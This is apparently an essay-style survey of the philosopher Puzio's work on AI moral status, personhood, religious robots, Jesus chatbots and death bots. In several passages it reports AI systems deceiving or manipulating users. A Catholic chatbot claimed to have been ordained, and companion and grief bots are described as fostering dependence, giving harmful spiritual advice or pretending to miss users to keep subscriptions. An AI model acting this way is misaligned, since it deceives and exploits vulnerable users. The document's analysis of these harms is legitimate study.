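In 2026 Puzio and Maaike van der Horst, a doctoral candidate at Twente, turned to sex robots. Critics of the misogynistic design of humanoid models have mostly suggested offering more genders, ages, skin colours and body shapes. Van der Horst and Puzio want to go further by combining new materialism with a queer reading of Jacques Lacan's psychoanalysis, according to the abstract in the University of Twente's *I Built a Lesbian Sex Robot* (2026). They have already replied to one commentary, by Hayate Shimizu and Masaki Ooka. In June 2026 Oliver Bendel, who has written on sex robots for years, objected to the article's lack of credit rather than to its argument. He argued that he and Tanja Kubes had earlier developed several proposals that the article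 presents as new, including a relational ontology and robots that change their form. Robophilosophy's *Queering Sex Robots* reports that he submitted his commentary after an exchange with Luciano Floridi, one of the journal's editors. An earlier post, Robophilosophy's *New Perspectives on Queering Sex Robots*, grants that the combination of the two theories is new. The neglected chapters appeared in a mostly German volume in 2020, but Puzio writes in German, so language does not excuse the omission.

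### Agency without moral status

Agency in the network sense, which for Puzio requires no intentions, implies nothing about moral status. The chatbot that recommended ibuprofen is an agent in this sense, but so is the metal weight on the hotel key, and nobody wrongs the weight by melting it down. A hurricane makes more difference to events than a newborn does but has no greater claim on us, so a being's claim does not grow with its effect on events.

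In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use a more demanding concept of agency and conclude that language models are not autonomous agents. For them, an autonomous agent keeps itself in existence through its own activity, generates its own norms and initiates its interactions with its surroundings. Things can go well or badly for such a being, which gives us at least a first reason to care how we treat it. Software that sends emails and buys things without waiting for a prompt comes closer to initiating its own interactions than a chatbot does, but it still doesn't sustain itself as an animal does. Barandiaran and Almendros also hold that language models transform human agency, so their disagreement with Puzio is partly about what to call an agent.

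In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) try to argue from the materiality of AI systems to their moral standing. Like Puzio, they draw on Haraway and Barad, and they describe data centres, energy grids, training texts and chat interfaces as the bodies of AI systems. They do not claim that current systems are conscious. Because nobody can verify a machine's inner states, they want moral consideration to depend on relational and embodied capacities. But their argument uses "body" in two senses. They appeal to Merleau-Ponty, for whom the body is that through which someone perceives the world, whereas a data centre's power supply is a body only in the sense that any physical object is. Puzio's claim that language models are material requires only the second sense, which makes it easier to defend.

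### Who pays for the damaged kidney

If the workers, the model, the company, the phone and the patient all acted, the company's lawyers could describe their client as one participant among many. Puzio partly answers this objection. Chatbot companies commonly tell users to check what the chatbot writes, which places the burden on the man with the sore back. Puzio moves the focus away from the individual user and counts the company's decisions about training and caution as part of what happened. On this point, her view makes it harder for a company to avoid blame.

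As with the torn artery, responsibility for the harm depends on who could have foreseen and prevented it, which a list of contributors does not establish. Pasandi and Pasandi discuss a 2024 case in which a family sued Character.ai, a provider of companion chatbots, after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had spent a long time talking to one. They also cite an analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts that identified six kinds of harmful behaviour in companion AI, and a Harvard Business School study of the companion app Replika. The study found that changes to the app's personality, which the company made without consulting users, caused a measurable decline in their mental health. The company, not its servers, decided on these changes, and users could not reverse them. This research does not settle the lawsuit, but it helps to establish what companies can know and control.

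Puzio can distinguish a company's agency from that of its cooling water, because she stresses the "diversity and specificities of agencies". But to explain the difference, we have to mention that people in a company can understand a warning, foresee an injury and choose to act. Defenders of the properties approach have always assigned responsibility by capacities like these. Spreading agency across a network weakens corporate responsibility only if we assume that blame spreads in the same way.

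### Persons and personas

Companies give language models names, characters and a way of saying "I", so these models raise a question of personhood that robot surgery did not. In *AI and the Disruption of Personhood* (2025), part of a collection edited by Henry Shevlin, Puzio asks whether AI technologies can be persons, and whether they can be part of a human being's personhood, as when someone lives on in a bot. Unlike the biological term "human", "person" is a moral term here, and applying it to someone implies how others must treat them.

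The word "disruption" in the title recalls the Twente programme, whose members study how technologies unsettle the concepts people use to judge them. A language model with a persona is a good example. The same model can hold thousands of conversations at once, as a patient tutor in one and a flirtatious companion in another. If there were a person here, it is unclear whether that person would be the model, the character or the single conversation, and deleting each would be a different act. Our concept of a person developed among beings with one body and one continuous life, and it does not settle this case.

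It doesn't follow that we should replace the concept with a relational one. When mechanical ventilators began to keep bodies breathing after the brain had stopped working, doctors could no longer clearly tell from the old signs whether a patient was dead. They responded by adding a criterion, the irreversible loss of brain function, which is a fact about the individual patient. The properties approach could handle that disruption, and it might handle this one too. For example, its proponents could work out which part of an AI system could have experiences before asking whether it does.

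The question of whether a machine could be part of someone's personhood is closer to Puzio's earlier work on hybrids. A woman with a speech impairment might have used the same AI system for years to phrase what she says. It has learned her jokes and her way of refusing an invitation, and friends recognise her in its sentences. If the company withdraws it, saying that she lost a tool seems too weak. Puzio (2024) had told Jecker that there never was a "pure human", and on that view the system could be part of who the woman is. Her distress alone would not prove that it is, since people also grieve when a friend moves abroad, though the two were never one person. The better evidence is that she can no longer do things by which others knew her. That loss gives the company a duty to her, but it leaves open whether the company owes the system anything.

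### The moral ladder

Asking whether a machine is a person often means asking how high it ranks morally. Puzio attacks the ranking itself in *Dangerous gatekeeping* (2026), which begins, "Philosophers love a hierarchy." She describes a ladder of moral worth with humans at the top, a few "higher" animals beneath them, plants and rocks at the bottom, and artificial agents not yet placed on it. She writes that debates about AI have revived the urge to police the moral boundary. Her opening refers to "many commentators" without singling anyone out.

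Most philosophers do place humans at the top of the moral hierarchy, as Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, and the phrase "full moral status" suggests that nothing could rank higher. Schwitzgebel then asks whether some future beings might. This should trouble anyone who is comfortable with the hierarchy, because if greater intelligence justifies ranking humans above dogs, it could also justify ranking more intelligent beings above humans.

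In her 2024 articles, Puzio gives two reasons for abandoning the moral hierarchy: rankings by human attributes exclude people who lack them, and each kind of being has its own way of being. These are good reasons against a single scale of worth, but they don't show that the properties approach is responsible for it, because deciding who counts is different from ranking those who do. Singer, for example, counts every sentient being and gives equal weight to equal interests, whatever the species. Pasandi and Pasandi reject properties such as sentience as a test, but still propose "graduated" standing with a four-tier assessment.

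Some situations also force a choice. If a data centre catches fire and a firefighter can save either an unconscious technician or the servers running a much-loved chatbot, the firefighter should save the technician. Puzio could object that the right choice depends on the situation and requires no general scale. That may be true, but she would still have to say which features of the situation make it right to save the technician. The number of relationships can't explain it, because the chatbot may have more. An obvious answer is that the technician can suffer and has a life to lose, while we have far less reason to believe this of the servers.

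Humans still decide which relationships count, even without a moral hierarchy. In *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021), Sætra asked whether granting robots moral standing because of how humans relate to them avoids human chauvinism. The question also applies to Puzio's alternative, since people would have to weigh even the relations that no human notices.

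### Machines that invite a response

Those people may judge badly, and companies have an interest in their misjudgments. *Dangerous liaisons* develops this objection against the view that human beings have moral status because of the practices in which they come to respect and value one another, rather than because of their traits. People often get such relations wrong, and social AI raises the risk by imitating both the traits and the forms of interaction that we consider morally relevant. The objection is therefore also a problem for the properties approach, since a convincing display of feeling can mislead someone looking for feeling.

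Pasandi and Pasandi cite an experiment with 1,163 participants in which four features did most to increase the moral consideration that participants thought an AI deserved: a physical body, helpful behaviour, independent decisions and the expression of emotion. Pasandi and Pasandi take the result as support for their relational framework. It supports *Dangerous liaisons* at least as well, because a product team can add every one of these features to make a device more popular. Such responses are a poor guide to what people owe a machine if somebody chose its features to produce them.

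The abstract of *Dangerous liaisons* does not mention Puzio, and the view it criticises is nearer to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's than to hers. She too denies that ethics can depend on how a being appears to someone. Her work on language models also allows another reply. A man who believes that his companion chatbot loves him sees only a small part of a network, which may also include a company that earns more from longer conversations and workers who rated affectionate replies more highly. Learning about them would give him a reason to distrust the affection without having to settle whether the chatbot is conscious.

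The reply is good, but it proves too much unless Puzio adds to it. A nurse's kindness also has a network behind it, including her training, her wages and the hospital's rules for speaking to patients, and she may be faking some of it at the end of a long shift. A patient who learns this might trust her kindness a little less, but would have no reason to doubt that she matters for her own sake, because she gets tired and feels pain whatever the hospital taught her to say.

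## Religious robots, religious chatbots and death bots, 2023 to 2026

Some of the machines that people respond to personally are used in churches and temples, and Puzio was writing about them before she published the eco-relational approach. In 2023 she edited a collection on theology and AI with the theologians Nicole Kunkel and Hendrik Klinge. Its title, *Alexa, wie hast du's mit der Religion?*, is Gretchen's question to Faust in Goethe's play, "How do you feel about religion?", addressed to Amazon's voice assistant. According to *Künstlich intelligent nach dem Menschen fragen*, an August 2023 interview with Puzio on Jesus.ch, the contributors discuss what churches could do with AI, such as organising events, sorting members' data, composing music and putting texts into simple language. The Network for Theology and AI began some years earlier, when few researchers worked on the subject.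 Its members hold conferences and colloquia and publish books.

In the same interview, Puzio was asked whether theology should use the soul to tell humans from machines. She answered that this ends the discussion too quickly. She said that humans have already had to give up the claim that only they communicate, show empathy or use tools, and that nobody can say how to detect a soul. Her first point is weaker than it looks, because seeing chimpanzees use tools refuted a claim about observable behaviour, and no such observation could refute a claim about the soul. Her second point is enough for her purpose, since a bishop who has to decide whether a robot may read a psalm must do so without a test for souls.

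### What religious robots do

*Robot, let us pray! Can and should robots have religious functions?* (Puzio, 2023) addresses the two questions in its subtitle. It came out in Arabic in 2025 as *لنُصلِّ أيها الروبوت!*. Puzio puts the number of religious robots worldwide at about twenty. BlessU-2, from Germany, gives blessings in several languages. SanTO looks like a Catholic saint, recites sacred texts and accompanies people in prayer. Mindar, which represents the bodhisattva Kannon, conducts Zen ceremonies in a Japanese temple. Other robots have religious tasks only as a secondary use. Pepper, a general-purpose social robot, has performed at Buddhist funerals in Japan, where it costs less than a human priest.

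Scholars of religion do not agree on what religion is, so Puzio does not try to say what would make a robot religious in itself. She calls a robot religious if people use it in religious practice. It follows almost automatically that robots can have religious functions, because they already recite and bless in front of people who pray. This does not settle whether a blessing from BlessU-2 is a blessing or only sounds like one, which a believer would want to know.

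Puzio considers two objections. One, which applies the properties approach to prayer, is that a robot cannot properly pray, preach or console because it lacks consciousness, sentience and free will. Puzio replies that this depends on the task. A searching conversation about faith may require certain mental abilities, but reading a text to someone who can't read it doesn't. She adds that a machine's lack of consciousness can help, because people may tell it things they would be ashamed to tell a priest.

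The other objection is that a robot has no religious experience to share. Puzio answers that we can't check other people's religious experiences either, and that a simulation may be useful, as it is in therapy. She also suggests that robots have a new kind of experience through their dealings with people. But this is a different sense of "experience". A robot that stores what a patient said last week has experience in roughly the way a logbook does, while the objection concerns having met God or lived through doubt. A widower who asks a chaplain whether prayer helped her after her own loss wants testimony, and a robot has none to give. The American group Catholic Answers ran into this problem when its chatbot "Father Justin" told users it had been ordained in Rome.

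Catholic teaching on the sacraments supports Puzio against the second objection but not the first. A Mass said by a priest who has lost his faith is still valid, so the minister need not have religious experience. But the minister must intend to do what the Church does, and whether a robot can intend anything depends on its properties. Puzio expects Christians to distinguish between a robot that reads texts and one that takes part in sacraments, and the requirement of intention would be one good reason to do so.

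### The Catholic argument

In *Robot Theology*, a chapter in the edited collection, Puzio (2023) argues from a Catholic perspective that religious robots are "fundamentally plausible", because Christians already use many kinds of things as religious media or representations of the divine. Her examples in the companion article include relics, mountains, palm branches, bells and candles. She remarks that Catholics can bless almost anything, even weapons. The Church also supported automata in the Middle Ages and the early modern period, though their abilities looked like magic to onlookers.

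This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine is the wrong kind of object for a church, but it is a weaker defence of a machine that talks. Unlike a candle, a talking machine can misstate a doctrine or ask a mourner for her phone number, and Puzio asks how a robot differs from a book as a medium. *Robot Theology* concludes that the reasons for accepting religious technology lie in people's preferences and in ideas that vary with time and culture, rather than in the technology. That may well explain why visitors to a Japanese temple accept Mindar, but whether a parish ought to accept a robot that gives bad advice to a grieving teenager depends a good deal on the technology.

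### Benefits and dangers

The first main benefit Puzio identifies is access. People who are ill or disabled could use streaming, translation and virtual reality to attend a funeral they would otherwise miss, and special equipment might let them touch or smell religious objects. In *A NAO Robot Performing Religious Practices*, Puzio (2024) warns that such access must not become a second-class form of participation for people whom a community could include in person. Most of these benefits come from the video link or the headset, though, and don't require a robot.

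Puzio's central argument concerns the existential questions that hospital patients often ask, such as why they are suffering or what comes after death. Because social robots are increasingly used in hospitals, she asks whether they should remain atheist or agnostic, or whether designers should prepare them for patients' religious needs. Developers seem to have neglected these needs. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the computer scientist David Wingate describes studies in which AI systems encouraged users to discuss life's challenges with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with a pastor, a rabbi or an imam. These studies also suggest a simpler remedy than building a religious robot, which is to have an ordinary robot offer to call the chaplain.

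The same closeness also creates dangers. In AI and Faith's *Designing 'Waldo,' Our Unitarian Universalist Robot*, Puzio says that people will trust robots even if they think the machines have no consciousness, and that people in religious settings are often old, ill or in crisis. They may tell a robot things that a company could store or exploit. Many of them don't know how robots work, so they may also believe that a robot that looks like a saint has supernatural powers.

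Celeste, a robot in the form of a Catholic angel, shows how design can lead to discrimination. It has a woman's name and a man's voice, which users can't change, and it plays magical-sounding tones before it speaks. Puzio thinks this makes it seem like a male religious authority whom users are supposed to worship. Celeste also has trouble recognising speech, especially from people with an accent. Users have to place a finger or hand on a small opening in its base to communicate with it. Puzio considers this intimacy needless, and particularly unsuitable given the history of abuse in churches.

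She answers both of her questions with a qualified yes. The robots should be of high quality, which she thinks BlessU-2, SanTO and Celeste are not. Developers should test the robots with users and involve theologians. The robots should also serve a purpose that justifies the expense, and should not aim to replace human relationships altogether.

### Tretter's objection

Max Tretter, a theologian at Erlangen, thought that Puzio had consulted the disciplines in the wrong order. In *When discussing the desirability of religious robots*, Tretter (2024) argues that just as anyone planning a surgical robot would ask doctors and patients whether they want it, anyone planning a robot that prays should first ask those who would pray with it. Philosophers can say whether a religious robot would violate basic ethical principles, but Tretter thinks its desirability depends on the faith of the people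 concerned, and that philosophy should complement their theologies rather than the other way round.

Puzio said she treated religious robots mainly philosophically because theological and religious views of them are diverse and sometimes conflict. Tretter replies that philosophers' views conflict too, and imagines what Martin Heidegger and Luciano Floridi would each say about a praying robot. His reply refutes her reason as she stated it. He is also right that one can't judge a blessing by machine without some view of what a blessing is.

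But a hospital that buys one robot for a ward of Catholics, Muslims and atheists needs rules that all of them can accept, and no single theology will supply them. Tretter assumes that robots in religious settings mostly don't affect the non-religious, which is true in a temple but not in a hospital ward. He also moves rather quickly from believers to their theologies. An elderly parishioner may enjoy praying with SanTO while her bishop's theologians disapprove, or the reverse, and asking "the believers" doesn't settle whom to follow. It would be sensible to let each community decide whether it wants such a robot, within limits on deception and discrimination that don't depend on its creed. Puzio had already written the theological treatment that Tretter called for, in *Robot Theology*, though only for Catholics.

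### A robot at the Katholikentag

Puzio planned to ask believers about religious robots at the Katholikentag, a five-day gathering of German Catholics, in Erfurt in May 2024. The organisers expected up to 20,000 people and about 500 events. Puzio, who belonged to the working group on digitisation, was to run workshops with a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall that she had borrowed from Twente. Her article on the project appeared before the event and has no results. In it she asks whether people can have religious experiences with a social robot, how believers react when a robot performs a religious practice, and whether believers raise different ethical questions from other people.

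Press coverage of the gathering gives only a rough idea of the reception. Publik-Forum, a German magazine on religion and society, reported that visitors were curious about new technologies, including robots in church, although the technology had connection problems. This curiosity is weak evidence of religious experience, because people who go to see a robot at a festival have chosen to be there and would probably also be curious about a robot with no religious purpose. To answer Puzio's questions, someone would have to observe how people respond once the novelty has worn off, for example in a care home that has used a robot at evening prayer for several months.

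### Red lines for religious AI

Chatbots have spread faster than robots, since a company needs only a language model and an app to offer one. Nature's *The chatbots claiming to be Jesus* reports on a philosopher's analysis of five chatbots that speak as Jesus. No church had developed or endorsed any of them, and most belonged to private companies. It was unclear which texts the developers had used for training. The chatbots were free but showed advertisements, which one service removed for a subscription fee.

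Puzio and her former critic Tretter responded to this kind of development in *Red Lines for Religious AI*, a letter to *Nature* (Tretter and Puzio, 2025). They propose four limits that are stricter than baseline AI laws and ethical guidelines. According to the summary on PhilPeople, they want to reduce risks that include religious or political manipulation, spiritual abuse and dependence.

These harms differ and call for different protections. An operator who has a Jesus chatbot recommend a candidate before an election manipulates its users for someone else's benefit. If the chatbot tells a woman that God wants her to return to a violent husband, the harm is spiritual abuse, even if nobody at the company planned it. A man who can no longer make a decision without consulting the app has become dependent on it, though every answer may have been harmless. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves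 as machines would help little in any of these cases, because the users may already know that they are typing to software.

This supports the demand for stricter limits, and Puzio's relational thinking helps to explain why. The sentence "go back to him" has more force when it comes from a figure the woman has prayed to since childhood than when it comes from an anonymous assistant. The company profits from a relationship with Jesus that it did not create. A regulator who looked only at the chatbot's words, or only at the model's capacities, would miss much of the danger.

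### How death bots work

A death bot similarly uses an older relationship. *When the Digital Continues After Death* (Puzio, 2023) describes how people or their relatives upload photos, recordings, messages and social media posts, which a program turns into a likeness that can hold a conversation. The company StoryFile films clients answering questions about their lives, and relatives later talk to an avatar based on the recordings. Joshua Barbeau used Project December, a website that the programmer Jason Rohrer had built on the language model GPT-3. He supplied text from his dead partner, Jessica, and had long conversations with the resulting chatbot, which he found comforting.

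Unlike a recording, a language model that imitates a dead person produces sentences that the person never said and might have rejected. Puzio points out that opinions depend on their time and context, so an avatar's new statements would probably not match what the dead person would think today. She also distinguishes an avatar, which changes little, from a virtual persona, which keeps learning and is easier for users to mistake for a living person.

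Puzio adopts a distinction between strong artificial immortality, which is the goal of mind uploading, and weak artificial immortality, in which only a representation of the person remains. Death bots offer the weak kind, so they do not make anyone immortal in the transhumanist sense. Some companies blur this distinction. LifeNaut, for example, invites users to make a "digital back-up of their mind and genetic code".

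### What a Christian view adds

In a later article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, Puzio observes that religions have long been central to mourning and that companies are increasingly taking over this role. She examines death bots from a Christian perspective under three headings: anthropology and relationality, vulnerability and deception, and justice for humans and the Earth. The third includes effects that a mourner doesn't see, such as the electricity used by a bot that may run for decades. She ends with the Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann and a hope "grounded in the present".

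Her 2023 article had already drawn the main theological contrast. For Christians, the afterlife means salvation and closeness to God, whereas people make and control a digital afterlife and can enter it while still alive. Christians therefore have a reason to reject advertising that presents a bot as eternal life, but not necessarily to reject the bot itself, just as they don't reject photographs of the dead for not being the resurrection.

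Puzio warns that a death bot company can use guilt, longing and love to raise its prices, and that the family may suffer a "second loss" if the company goes bankrupt. A church has less reason to keep mourners subscribed, but it could exploit them too, as the late medieval Church did when it sold indulgences for the souls of dead relatives. Clear rules about prices and service closures would protect mourners from either kind of provider.

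Puzio welcomes programs that psychologists have helped develop, online memorials that visitors open through a code on the gravestone, recorded testimony from Holocaust survivors, and help saying goodbye for people who could not attend the funeral. She insists on the dead person's consent, data protection and clear labelling. She also wants special care for children, who may not understand that the grandmother reading to them is dead. She objects to bots that replace human contact or manipulate their users, and lists making a digital copy of a former partner as a possible abuse.

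Other Christians are more hostile to griefbots. A Christian think tank calls them "deceptive", according to Premier Christian News' *New report warns Christians against falling into the trap of griefbots*. Puzio thinks that deception is a normal part of social life and that some forms are harmless, such as children's belief in Disney characters. Her position fits the evidence better, at least for adults like Barbeau, who set up his chatbot himself and so can hardly have been deceived by it.

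### Does a relational view favour death bots?

A relational view seems at first to favour death bots. If relationships partly make us who we are, a widow's tie to her husband does not end when he dies, and a bot might help sustain it, as letters and a grave do.

The relational view also has an advantage in explaining why the husband's consent matters. He no longer feels anything, so if only present sentience counts, it is hard to say how a bot could wrong him. A relational ethicist can say that his widow still owes him loyalty. A defender of the properties approach could reply that the wishes he had while alive still bind her, as a will does. Both answers work, but the relational one is closer to how mourners talk.

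Yet the same view gives reasons for suspicion. The husband can't answer, forgive or change his mind, so the widow's relationship is now partly with a language model and its owner. Rohrer, for example, had to move Project December to another model because the site did not comply with the guidelines of GPT-3's developer. Such a decision could change how "Jessica" spoke without Barbeau or Jessica having any part in it.

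Suppose a husband recorded stories for his wife before he died, and she listens to them on his birthday. Another widow has a bot that texts her at night that it misses her, usually in the week before her subscription runs out. Puzio would condemn this bot, since she told Jesus.ch that companies manipulate people when they pretend that a machine misses them or suffers. But both women relate to their dead husbands through technology, and the number or depth of their ties doesn't distinguish the cases. The cases differ in whether the husband agreed, whether the widow can stop without feeling that she is killing him, and whether the technology leaves her more or less able to live with her loss.

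The last of these is a question for research. In *Thanabots, fantasy, and the ethics of mourning*, Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos (2026) examine the diverse stances people take towards bots of the dead, using press reports about actual users and their own interviews with potential ones. Neither the reports nor the interviews can show how five years with such a bot affects a widow, compared with going without one.
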